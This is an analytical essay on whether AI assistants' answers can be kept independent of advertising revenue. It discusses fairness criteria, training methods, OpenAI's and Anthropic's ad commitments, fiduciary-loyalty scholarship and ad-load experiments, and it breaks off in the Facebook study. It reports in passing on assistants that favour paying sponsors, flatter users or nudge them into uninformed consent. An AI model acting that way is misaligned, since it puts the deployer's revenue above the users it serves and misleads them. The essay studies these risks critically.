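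The first two rules concern group averages, which can hide favoritism. An assistant might recommend sponsors over equally good rivals 70 percent of the time in beach towns and 30 percent in cities. If it handles as many requests about beach towns as about cities, it recommends sponsors and rivals equally often overall, even though payment affects every answer. Only counterfactual invariance rules out this dependence on payment.

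Payment is also easier to test than race or sex. A lender can't rerun an application with a different race and everything else unchanged, because race may have affected the applicant's schooling, address and income. A commission is a database entry that engineers can change before running the request again.

### When sponsors are better or worse than other businesses

If sponsors and other hotels differ in average quality, an assistant that prefers good hotels cannot both recommend the two groups at the same rate and treat hotels of equal quality alike. Suppose 30 percent of the hotels that pay are good, compared with 60 percent of those that don't, and the assistant recommends 50 percent of good hotels and 10 percent of poor ones, whether or not they pay. It then recommends 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 percent of sponsors and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34 percent of the others.

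The gap of 12 points is the product of two differences:

(0.5 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.12

Both rules can hold only if the assistant has no preference for good hotels or the two groups are equal in quality.

To give sponsors equal exposure without changing its other recommendations, the assistant would have to recommend 27 percent of poor sponsored hotels instead of 10 percent. The equal-exposure rule is meant to stop businesses from buying attention, but here it would make the assistant favor hotels that pay. If sponsors were better than average, perhaps because good hotels gain more from advertising when guests return, the rule would make the assistant recommend good hotels less often because they paid.

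Equal exposure is a poor target because users have no interest in sponsors receiving a proportional share of recommendations, though a sudden change in the exposure gap between sponsors and non-sponsors could be a useful warning. Equal treatment at equal quality is a better target, but it requires a measure of quality, and an error in that measure can hide favoritism. Counterfactual invariance, which requires the answer to stay the same no matter who pays, needs no such measure. That makes it the natural way to formalize the view that payment shouldn't matter at all.

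### Four ways to remove the influence of payment

The simplest method is to delete payment from the model's inputs. In a recommender, engineers drop the bid from the ranking formula and withhold commission data from the models that predict clicks. Past payments can still affect the ranking. Suppose Birch's commission kept the hotel at the top of the list for a year, where it got twice as many clicks as it would have lower down. A model trained on those clicks will overrate Birch unless engineers correct for position, for example by shuffling the order on a small share of requests. Deletion also fails if training still rewards commissions, because the model can learn from hotels' names which ones tend to pay.

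Engineers can instead penalize the model during training when its recommendations depend statistically on who pays. They measure the gap g between the recommendation rates of sponsors and other businesses, and subtract γ × g² from the reward, where γ (gamma) sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the gap across all hotels pushes the model to recommend sponsors and non-sponsors at equal rates overall, while calculating it within bands of similar quality pushes the model toward equal rates within each band. In a more elaborate version, engineers train a second network to predict from the model's scores which businesses pay, and penalize the model when the predictions are correct.

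A penalty reduces favoritism but doesn't eliminate it while revenue remains in the reward. If g is the gap by which the model favors sponsors, r is the reward per unit of that gap, and γg² is the penalty, training maximizes rg − γg², which is highest at g = r/(2γ). With r at 0.2 and γ at 1, the model favors sponsors by 10 percentage points. If bids triple, and r with them, it favors sponsors by 30 points. Raising γ to 10 reduces these gaps to 1 and 3 points. The method also requires engineers to know during training who pays, which breaks the promise of training separation.

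Training on pairs avoids that problem because the payments in the examples can be fictional. Engineers write two copies of a request that differ only in the sponsor. The assistant's context describes Birch as a paying partner in one copy and Alder as the paying partner in the other. Training penalizes the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. If the assistant recommends Birch in 30 percent of its answers to the first copy and 20 percent of its answers to the second, the divergence is 0.028, and training pushes it toward zero.

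The engineers still have to decide which details to treat as part of the payment. If they change only the label "partner" and leave Birch's paid description in both copies, the assistant learns to ignore the label and may still rely on the description. If they remove the description as well, they may teach the assistant to ignore a true and useful fact, such as new soundproof windows. The training may also fail when a sponsor uses a phrasing that none of the examples included.

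The fourth method is to write the answer first and let a separate system choose the ads afterwards. The answer y then depends only on the request x, while the ad depends on the request, the answer and the payments p. As long as nothing flows back from the ads,

P(y | x, p) = P(y | x)

and the answer satisfies payment independence without any penalty or special training. Information may flow from the answer to the ads. ChatGPT works this way when a user has switched on personalized ads, since OpenAI may then use the model's responses to choose an ad. The arrangement has an engineering advantage too: as EconoTimes reports, a failure in the ad system doesn't delay the reply.

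ChatGPT can't see ads by default, but a user can share one with it by selecting "Ask ChatGPT" on the ad. OpenAI allows later chats to draw on that conversation if the user has enabled chat history. OpenAI states that advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT tells users about a shared ad. Even so, someone who sees an ad for the hotel Birch may ask about Birch next, so what the hotel paid for the ad can affect which questions the user asks, even if it doesn't affect how ChatGPT answers them.

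### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind before it showed its first ad. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists five principles, including "answer independence", which begins, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI adds that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always separate and clearly labeled.

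OpenAI's opening sentence promises payment independence only for the answer. It refers to ads, so it doesn't clearly cover other income, such as a commission on a purchase. The statement about optimization goes further, toward training separation, because it concerns how the model was developed. But OpenAI doesn't define helpfulness there or name the metric it uses. A metric based on thumbs-up ratings would fit the promise, and so might one based on repeat visits, which also bring in advertising income.

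In another of the five principles, OpenAI says that it does not optimize for one such proxy, time spent in ChatGPT, and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Taken literally, that ranking means revenue matters only when two options are equally good for user trust and experience, though companies also use such language for much looser priorities.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives more detail on training. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI states its intention to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment is the closest OpenAI comes to ruling out a revenue term in the answering model's objective. The part about time is weaker than the January principle, because "non-beneficial" permits training for longer visits that OpenAI considers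 good for users.

OpenAI also commits never to use system messages, the instructions it gives a model before the user's first question, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. This commitment would forbid an instruction to list partner hotels first, but it would not cover a bias the model picked up by accident. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. It describes the Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

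These commitments leave gaps at each stage of development. Although the ad services are separate from the answering model, both can learn from the same data. If a user clicks an ad for Birch and returns to ask about parking, OpenAI could later use that conversation to train the answering model. Neither the principles nor the user help page specifies whether OpenAI filters out such conversations.

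The principles also don't specify which metrics OpenAI uses to choose between two versions of the answering model. If one version mentions more products, the ad system may find more matches and earn more, even if advertisers' bids stay the same. OpenAI could *prioritize* trust over revenue and still count that income when the two versions score equally on trust.

Product features are a third gap, because the Spec describes the model and "not the entire product". OpenAI could keep every answer independent and still choose the size of an ad or the buttons beside it with revenue in mind.

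### What changed after launch

The promise about answers has changed little since January, but the advertising around them has changed much more. When ads launched in February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant ad first. The help page now also lists advertisers' bids as a ranking factor. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced per-click bidding and tools that track purchases and sign-ups after an ad. Advertisers can now also run campaigns that OpenAI optimizes for those purchases and sign-ups.

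None of this breaks the promise, because it concerns which ad appears, not what the answer recommends. But it gives OpenAI more detailed information about which conversations lead to sales, so the lack of rules on training data and launch metrics matters more. The blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* states the worry: "Now OpenAI has something different to optimize for."

OpenAI's wording also varies in scope. In May, an OpenAI executive named Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). That phrase covers the model that writes ordinary answers, but not others whose text users also read, such as the one that writes a neutral introduction for each ad, according to EconoTimes. Sponsored Agents are even further from the core model. In October, OpenAI added a visual ad format that appears while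 ChatGPT generates an image, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

The rules on subject matter have loosened too. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that in August OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. The November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lets approved American advertisers promote products including mortgages, personal loans, health insurance and medical tests. In January, OpenAI kept ads away from the topic of "health". The help page now refers to "personal health", and the November policy bars ads from conversations about a sensitive condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend. A general question about blood tests, for example, might now qualify for an ad.

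Google has made statements about whether ads appear and how they look. Two days before OpenAI announced its plans in January, Google insisted that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Its statements about how ads look, such as the one in the job listing for Gemini ads, go back to the launch of AdWords in October 2000. A commenter in the forum thread *Our approach to advertising* quotes the launch announcement, which described the ads as "clearly separate from the search results". A company can keep that kind of promise and still train its answering model on revenue, because the promise covers only the layout of the page.

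### Popularity as a trace of payment

A model without payment data can still favor sponsors if it relies on traits that sponsors tend to share. Suppose that, among equally good hotels, 80 percent of sponsors belong to large chains, compared with 20 percent of hotels that don't pay. An assistant recommends 50 percent of the chain hotels and 20 percent of the independent ones because chains have more reviews. It therefore recommends 44 percent of sponsors and 26 percent of hotels that don't pay. Deleting every commission would change none of these recommendations, so the assistant passes a test of counterfactual invariance but fails a test of equal treatment at equal quality by 18 percentage points.

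A defender can reply that this assistant has no conflict of interest. Large chains would get the same advantage even if they paid nothing, and the deployer can't earn more by selling them a bigger one. Favoring famous brands may lead to bad advice, but engineers can correct it like any other error, for example by giving less weight to the number of reviews and more to their content.

The reply is weaker when the deployer's own ads create the popularity. If Birch advertises on ChatGPT, more people stay there and write reviews, and a later model may learn from those reviews that Birch is popular. The advertiser has then bought a better place in future answers, although no payment record reached the model. To detect this, the deployer would have to vary the advertising itself. It could withhold Birch's ads in randomly chosen cities for some months and check whether hotels like Birch fare worse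 there in the next model's answers.

It would also have to decide which effects of payment are acceptable. If Birch uses the income from its ads to install better windows, an assistant should take the quieter rooms into account. If the ads only make Birch's name more common in the training data, supporters of independence would want to remove the effect. Fairness researchers face the same choice when they decide which consequences of a protected attribute a model may use, because the mathematics can enforce either decision but can't determine which is right.

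### Ads beside an independent answer

An ad can change what a user chooses even when it doesn't change the assistant's answer. Suppose ChatGPT recommends Alder to everyone, and an ad for Birch appears underneath. If one traveler in ten books Birch instead, and these travelers have the same tastes as the rest, average welfare on the raters' scale falls from 0.80 to 0.78. Showing no ads but recommending Birch in a tenth of answers would cause the same loss.

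The ad system may be good at finding such moments, since it can read the conversation and sometimes the answer. It also learns from clicks, which are ambiguous evidence. OpenAI argues that a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant and helped someone "move forward", but people may also click on an ad that draws them away from a better option.

Supporters of independence can answer that a labeled ad leaves the user with an honest recommendation to compare it with. The user can read the case for Alder, see that Birch paid to appear, and choose between them. Some people will find something they prefer through the ad, which is the benefit OpenAI claims for its ads. If the deployer sells a place in the answer itself, the user can't make that comparison.

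That defense depends on users noticing the label. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the colored background of Google's ads eventually faded to white, and how the words "sponsored link" became a yellow badge and later a small bold "Ad". OpenAI prohibits advertisers from imitating ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough to mislead users, but OpenAI itself designs the label.

A deployer can protect users further by setting a minimum standard for ads. It might show the ad for Birch only if the user's estimated loss from choosing Birch over the recommended hotel is below 0.05. It can also keep ads out of conversations where bad advice would do the most damage, as OpenAI does for users who disclose serious financial hardship or unstable housing. The first measure requires the deployer to estimate user welfare when choosing ads, which it did not have to do to keep the answer independent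 of payment.

### Independent answers that serve users badly

An answer can be independent of payment and still be bad, as with the assistant that always picks Hotel C because of bad data. Supporters can fairly say that independence was never meant to guarantee good answers. A deployer has no financial reason to keep an error that doesn't favor anyone who pays, and can find and fix it through ordinary testing. The deployer can also promise a minimum standard of quality alongside independence.

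Making answers independent of who pays doesn't prevent errors that favor advertisers as a group. Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. One assistant suggests a regular bedtime and less coffee, while another suggests a new mattress and compares several brands fairly. The second assistant's answer stays the same no matter which mattress company pays or how much, so it passes every test of payment independence. But its answers create more opportunities to sell ads, so the deployer has a financial reason to prefer it. The same is true of an assistant that gives every user a long comparison when a short answer would do.

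OpenAI's separate promise not to optimize for time spent covers the long comparison but not the mattress. To rule out both, a deployer would have to ensure that nobody trains or selects the assistant for the income its answers bring in, whichever advertiser pays.

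## The case for removing the revenue interest

A company that adopts a weight, a floor or an independence rule still decides how to apply it. Suppose it promises to keep average user welfare above 0.75 and chooses each year which survey to measure it with. Two reasonable surveys put its assistant at 0.74 and 0.76. If the current version brings in a lot of revenue, the company has a financial reason to prefer the second survey, and its staff can find honest arguments for doing so.

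Supporters of removing the revenue interest argue that correcting the model's behavior is not enough while the company making the correction still profits from weakening it. They draw on the law of *fiduciaries*, people such as trustees, doctors and lawyers who must put someone else's interests ahead of their own.

### Loyalty as a goal for AI design

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, applied this idea to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimize conflicts of interest, disclose the rest and put users first. Their first criterion is that designers deliberately eliminate clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn money for the system's creators. They doubt that disclosure is enough, because companies tend to bury conflicts in terms of use that nobody reads or, where the law forbids that, repeat the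 notices so often that people click them away.

A human adviser has a salary and a reputation to think about, whereas an AI assistant presumably has no interests of its own. Aguirre and colleagues therefore think an assistant could be more loyal than any doctor or lawyer. But the company's interest would remain, so they say loyal AI "demands modification of this business model."

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns loyalty into a design procedure for organizations that owe fiduciary duties. The designer establishes the setting in which the system will work, identifies the people it must serve, assesses their best interests, and aligns the system with those interests. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which AI systems the law should cover. They also explain why a user's consent gives weak protection. A system trained to maximize ad clicks,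 for example, can learn to present choices so that people agree to things they don't understand.

They also describe an economic argument for fiduciary duties. A client can't write a contract that covers every decision an expert will make, so the law fills the gaps with a general duty of loyalty, and the expert charges more to make up for the opportunities they forgo. On this view, part of a subscriber's fee compensates the assistant's deployer for turning down Hotel Birch's commission.

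### What a developer owes its users

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) places the duty of loyalty to users on the company behind the assistant. It uses "developer" to mean whoever exercises the relevant control, so a deployer that sets the training objective owes users that duty when setting it. The company decides how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users can't inspect the training, and over months they come to trust the assistant with personal information and build work habits around it.

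A company that has control over users who rely on it is their fiduciary only if it has also undertaken to act in their interest. Employers, for example, have great power over their employees' welfare but don't owe them this kind of loyalty. Lange argues that the company makes this undertaking through design, because an assistant that expresses attentiveness and concern invites people to rely on it. Courts typically recognize such undertakings even when the written terms disavow them. The duty is clearest for companion apps, but it can also apply to a general-purpose assistant that someone uses for months and entrusts with personal context.

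This step is the most disputable, because a friendly salesperson also shows concern for customers without becoming their trustee. Lange answers that a shopper buys a specified good in a single exchange, while the user of an assistant receives continuing support from a company that can change the terms at any time. That answer is persuasive in the case of someone who has discussed their health with an assistant for months, but much less so for someone who asks it once to suggest a hotel.

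Where the duty applies, a developer does not fulfill it just by making the model behave better. Lange writes that a correction "can improve the system's outputs while leaving the conflict intact", because the developer keeps its interest in engagement and makes every later decision under the same conflict. A developer can also breach the duty without causing harm. A trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she personally profits from does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the client was entitled to a judgment uninfluenced by the trustee's own profit.

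The baseline guarantee therefore falls short of a duty of loyalty even with a margin of zero, because a company could prove that its revenue term left no user worse off and still breach that duty. Someone who cares only about outcomes will find this standard excessive, and may ask why users should give up a service that does them no harm. In practice, though, users rarely see such proof, and the company that would have to supply it controls the data.

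Lange objects to only some measures of how people respond. Loyalty requires training on signals that track user benefit. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for that benefit, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or monetization create a conflict of interest from the start, because they link the company's decisions about the assistant to its own income.

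Removing the revenue interest would leave some faults that look like disloyalty. Assistants trained on human ratings tend to flatter people because raters reward agreement, and Lange notes that this happens whatever the developer's revenue model.

### Eliminate, neutralize or cease

Fiduciary law ranks the remedies for a conflict of interest. A fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if possible. If not, they must neutralize it so that it doesn't shape their judgment. If neither is possible, they must stop the conflicted activity. The SEC's withdrawn proposal also included the first two remedies. The deployer of a travel assistant, for example, could eliminate the conflict over hotels by ending its commission deals. If it kept the deals, it would have to prevent them from influencing the assistant's recommendations, or stop recommending hotels if it couldn't.

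Lange would accept four measures as steps toward neutralizing an interest in engagement:

- The company separates the teams responsible for engagement and retention from those that design training and evaluation.
- Independent reviewers check training and evaluation against users' interests, and the company documents its reasons whenever it puts engagement first.
- The company records the basis for decisions that affect users, in a form that outsiders or regulators can examine later.
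- Identifiable people inside the company answer for those decisions.

All four concern people and records, unlike a KL penalty or a multiplier. A welfare floor could be part of such a system only if the people who set its level had no stake in revenue.

Even these measures might not be enough. A firm can keep a financial adviser's commission away from the advice because the two are separate. But Lange argues that in commercial assistants, the engagement metric is so closely tied to the optimization target that current methods struggle to separate them. The four measures neutralize the conflict only if engineers can separate the two; otherwise, the activity must stop.

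Lange overstates the technical obstacle in one respect, because a company can drop retention and revenue data from training today, as training separation requires. Removing the company's interest is harder when people's ratings reward the same pleasant habits that keep them coming back, because the ratings then partly reflect that interest even though they contain no revenue figures. Lange also doesn't say whether a company would have to stop training on retention metrics or give up its whole commercial product. It could survive the first change but not the second.

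If a company must eliminate any conflict of interest it can, then a successful assistant without ads suggests that its rivals must drop their ads, however well they separate them from answers. But Lange doesn't go that far, because loyalty requires only that commercial interest not subordinate the user's interests, "not that it be absent". Removing the interest in this sense means keeping it out of decisions that affect users. Lange also warns that developers may adopt some of the measures to claim compliance while leaving the conflict unchanged.

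### Anthropic's ad-free pledge

Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude, made the best-known commercial commitment of this kind on 4 February 2026, days before ChatGPT's first ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* promised no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on Claude's responses, and no product placements that users didn't ask for. Anthropic wanted Claude to "act unambiguously in our users' interests".

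In its statement, Anthropic says that people reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine, and that an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. It gives the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising incentives would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads would also have to consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. Anthropic adds that how models turn the goals they are given into specific behavior is still poorly understood, so an advertising incentive could have unpredictable results.

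Keeping ads separate from answers, as OpenAI promises to do, would not satisfy Anthropic. Separate ads still reward the company for how long people stay and how often they return, whereas the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but argues that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" as companies build them into revenue targets. ChatGPT ads have spread to new formats and subjects, which fits this prediction, although OpenAI still promises answers independent of ads.

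Anthropic's pledge to keep ads out of Claude still stands. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the filing. Its $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use of its models and from subscriptions. In late November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that Anthropic still ruled out ads in Claude, but that the listing and the company's financial commitments could test the pledge. According to Rijo, those commitments include at least $269 billion for computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

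A company can abandon a voluntary pledge. Anthropic has not promised to keep Claude ad-free permanently, only to be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the approach. The Decoder's *Anthropic pledges to keep Claude ad-free* recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had similar worries about advertising in chatbots before his company adopted it.

The pledge also doesn't fully remove the revenue interest. Anthropic plans to let Claude handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, and says that users, not advertisers, should initiate any dealings with third parties. But it doesn't say whether it might take a commission. Even when a user initiates the exchange by asking for a hotel, a commission from one hotel would give Anthropic a reason to prefer that Claude choose it.

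### What subscriptions reward

A company that runs no ads still wants revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. The February statement's claim that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover the company as well as the model.

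A company that sells subscriptions earns more when subscribers stay longer. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and 90 percent of subscribers renew each month. The average subscriber stays for 10 months and pays $200. If a more flattering assistant raises renewals to 92 percent, the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and pays $250. That 25 percent increase gives the company a strong reason to make the assistant please people, whether or not it helps them.

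Aguirre and colleagues answered this objection in advance. They argue that conflicts arise when revenue depends on how an assistant operates, and that a company can avoid them by tying revenue to whether people use it. The company could charge a subscription or include the assistant in the price of a phone. A subscriber pays the same $20 whether the assistant recommends Alder or Birch, so the company has no stake in the choice. Under a flat fee, longer conversations also cost the company more in computing and earn it nothing extra.

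This reply works against sponsorship but only partly against retention, because the assistant's behavior affects whether people renew. Metered pricing weakens it further. If customers pay by the amount of text a model writes, a 2,000-word answer earns the company twice as much as a 1,000-word one. Business customers who watch their bills may notice unnecessary length, but customers who can't tell how long an answer needed to be will not.

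Lange's standard covers these cases because it counts any metric tied to retention or monetization as a conflict, regardless of who pays. A consistent defender of removal would ask a subscription company to keep renewals and upgrades out of training too. In its statement, Anthropic criticizes engagement metrics but does not commit to this.

### Who pays for free users

Advertising can also fund access for people who can't or won't subscribe. Anthropic promoted its ad-free pledge with a Super Bowl commercial in which an AI therapist gives bland advice and then pitches a dating app, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). Altman called the campaign dishonest, saying OpenAI would never run ads that way. He added that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the United States, and that Anthropic serves "an expensive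 product to rich people", as PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* reported.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, examine this argument with an economic model. A single company without competitors publishes a menu of plans and commits to it. Each plan has a response quality q, a price T and an ad load α (alpha) between 0 and 1. Users differ only in how much they value quality, a number θ (theta) spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user's benefit is

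θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

where δ is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys, for example because sponsors distort recommendations or wary users withhold information. Providing quality q costs the company q²/2 in computing. Its advertising revenue from each user is

λqα + r × (α − α²/2)

The first term rises with quality because a better assistant can match ads to people more accurately, and λ here measures the strength of that effect. The second term, scaled by r, is the ad revenue that does not depend on quality.

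Without ads, the half of users who value quality least get no useful service. An extra unit of quality in a cheap plan is worth θ to the user it is meant for. But it also makes that plan more attractive to the share 1 − θ of users who value quality more, so the company has to give each of them a better deal to keep them from switching down. The net return is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, which is negative when θ is below one half. Above one half, the company provides quality of 2θ − 1, so a user at 0.75 gets 0.5, although quality of 0.75 would be worth its cost. The company's interest in selling upgrades harms subscribers in the same model that supports advertising.

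Ads make some of the missing service profitable. In one of the paper's examples (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15), the formulas imply that the bottom quarter of users still get nothing useful, the next 42 percent gain, and the top third lose. The losers include the 15 percent who see no ads. The plans below theirs have become worse, so the company can charge more for the same ad-free service, and the price of the best plan rises by about 5 percent. Consumer surplus, the total benefit to users after what they pay, falls by about 17 percent. The company gains more than users lose, so what Ji and colleagues call social welfare, the sum of consumer surplus and the company's profit, rises.

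A limit on ads can do better than either extreme. Ji and colleagues give an example with δ at 0.9, λ at 0.5 and r at 0.18:

| Limit on ad load | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.03155 |
| At most 78 percent of a full load | 0.04898 |
| Complete ban | 0.04167 |

The cap makes cheap plans more useful, which forces the company to offer premium users a better deal. It also leaves enough advertising revenue to keep funding quality. But the example assumes that a full load of ads makes an assistant 90 percent less useful. With the milder numbers above, setting the limit slightly below a full load makes users as a group worse off, because some lose their only useful service. A complete ban would still leave users as a group better off than no limit. The right cap therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real assistant.

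The model is a useful warning against judging ads only by their effect on the people who see them, but it has two weaknesses as a case for advertising. It assumes users know how much the ads reduce quality and choose plans accordingly, so it doesn't cover a traveler who never learns about the quieter hotel. It also predicts that a company without ads gives half its users nothing, yet Anthropic offers a free version of Claude. Companies may offer free versions to attract future subscribers or fund them from business contracts, and the model includes neither.

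Defenders of removal accept that access is a real concern. Aguirre and colleagues worried that loyal assistants might mainly reach people who can pay for them. Anthropic says its choice to go without ads has "tradeoffs" and points to capable small models for free users, discounts for nonprofits, and possible cheaper plans and regional pricing. These measures reach some of the people whose access ads would fund, but Anthropic doesn't show that they reach as many.

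The access argument also applies to only one form of removal. It supports letting a deployer sell ads, but not training the answering model on the ad income. A company could fund free service with ads and still maintain training separation, though it would give up any extra revenue that such training would have brought in. The conflict would remain, so the company would need Lange's measures to neutralize it.

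### Duties to millions of users

A lawyer can learn what each client wants and turn away a client whose interests clash with another's, but a deployer with a billion users can do neither. In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized a broader proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. Lange summarizes their objections as structural conflict, the difficulty of enforcement at scale, and the risk that the fiduciary label would displace stronger measures.

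The objection about serving many people has the clearest answer, because trustees and corporate directors already serve many people with conflicting interests. Benthall and Shekman describe them as having a duty of impartiality. They may treat people unequally, but they may not let self-interest or favoritism influence how they balance one group against another. A deployer could decide that quiet rooms matter more to light sleepers than a short walk does to everyone else, or the reverse, as long as commissions play no part in the decision. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work.

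Fiduciaries can also use a general standard instead of each person's tastes. American trustees, for example, must follow the prudent investor rule. Benthall and Shekman trace this rule to modern portfolio theory, a scientific account of how to balance risk and return. No comparable standard exists for good advice from an AI assistant.

The objection about structural conflict is harder to answer, because a company that owes loyalty to users also has owners who expect a return. Lange responds by limiting the claim to assistants that people use over long periods, and by asking for changes inside companies instead of relying on disclosure. Lange intends the proposal to complement regulation and competition policy. Aguirre and colleagues go further and want the business model to change, because they share the criticism that fiduciary duties for platforms could leave the advertising business intact.

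Enforcement remains the weakest point. Lange's measures would leave records for a regulator to examine, but the paper proposes no legal remedy for users. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the law might distinguish clear disloyalty, such as a worse choice that earns the assistant's creator a kickback, from cases where the user's wishes are uncertain. Sending a traveler to Birch for a $21 commission when Alder was quieter would be clear disloyalty, and a court could rule on it without deciding what is best for a billion people.

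## Can user welfare be measured well enough?

Weights and floors rely on a measure of user welfare, while payment independence and training separation do not. The case for preferring independence or separation therefore depends partly on how good the available measures are.

Ad-supported platforms have gathered evidence on this for more than a decade, mostly by changing the *ad load*, the amount of advertising in a feed, a page of search results or an hour of music. Ad load is a good way to test a proxy for user welfare because extra ads bring in money, users can see or hear them, and a company can vary their number at random. A proxy that barely changes when the number of ads nearly doubles is unlikely to reveal a slight bias in an assistant's advice.

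### Clicks and learned avoidance at Google

A short A/B test tends to favor more ads because they bring in more clicks immediately. Over time, though, people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's engineers call ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to separate this learning from the immediate effect of a change. One group of browsers gets the changed ads for several months while another gets the usual ones. Then both get the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people learned earlier.

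The engineers also showed the changed ads to a new random group each day to track the learning as it happened. For example, if people with long exposure clicked on 2.7 percent of ads and the new group clicked on 3.0 percent, the people with long exposure would have learned to click 10 percent less.

Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level. Each study usually took about three months, so Hohnhold and colleagues had very few data points for predicting the effect of the next change. Their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes this shift to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. In 2011, Google changed its auction to emphasize users' satisfaction after a click more. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which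 the paper describes as good for both users and the business.

Users can easily ignore an ad, and Google loses a payment when they do, so their behavior gave the company a financial reason to treat them better. But the engineers were measuring users' willingness to click on ads, which can rise even when users are no better off. For example, travelers could learn to click more after an ad leads them to a pleasant but overpriced hotel room.

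### Listening time at Pandora

The internet radio service Pandora ran a much longer experiment, lasting 21 months from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2018) analyzes data from almost 35 million listeners. Pandora put 1 percent of its listeners in each of nine groups and another 10 percent in a control group, and kept them in the same group throughout. The nine groups were scheduled to hear three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Because some slots went unsold and the changes applied only to the mobile app, the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour, compared with 3.6 for the control group.

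Each extra ad per hour reduced listening time in the final month by 2.1 percent. Most of the drop came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether, and about 18 percent came from shorter listening on the days they tuned in. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. A 1 percent increase in ads cut listening by about 0.02 percent in the first month and 0.07 percent by the end, so a month-long test would have missed about two-thirds of the effect.

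Even the full effect gives a company little reason to limit ads. Going from 3.6 to 4.6 ads an hour is a 28 percent increase and reduces listening hours by 2 percent, so Pandora would play about 25 percent more ads in total. Advertisers might then pay less for each one. Goli and colleagues had agreed with Pandora not to discuss what the results meant for its policies, so they don't estimate the most profitable ad load.

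Each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners who ended up paying for the ad-free version ($4.99 a month) by 0.14 percentage points, and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. A company that treated new subscriptions as a sign of satisfaction would have counted the first increase as a success, although people were paying to escape a service that had become worse.

Goli and colleagues also found that Pandora could not have learned all this from its ordinary records, without an experiment. One standard method, which compares the same listeners at different times, gave an estimated effect on listening hours three times as large as the experiment's. This is partly because people who listen all day use up the ads available to them, so a low ad load is a result of long listening as well as a cause of it. From the records alone, Pandora would also have wrongly concluded that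 more ads meant fewer subscriptions.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, which covered more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening took more than a year to settle, as it had in the first experiment, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. By giving different listeners different ad loads, the company could raise its subscription profits without lowering its advertising profits. Goli and colleagues say this might reduce consumer welfare.

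### Facebook with and without ads

Time and subscriptions are indirect measures, so economists have tried to estimate how much the service itself is worth to users in dollars. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, 0.5 percent of all users in 2022, from the day they open their accounts. In the spring of 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 13,449 of these users and 39,717 ordinary ones in 13 countries for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). Each person received one offer of between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. Facebook picked 2 percent of the answers at random and honored them, so people had a reason to answer truthfully.

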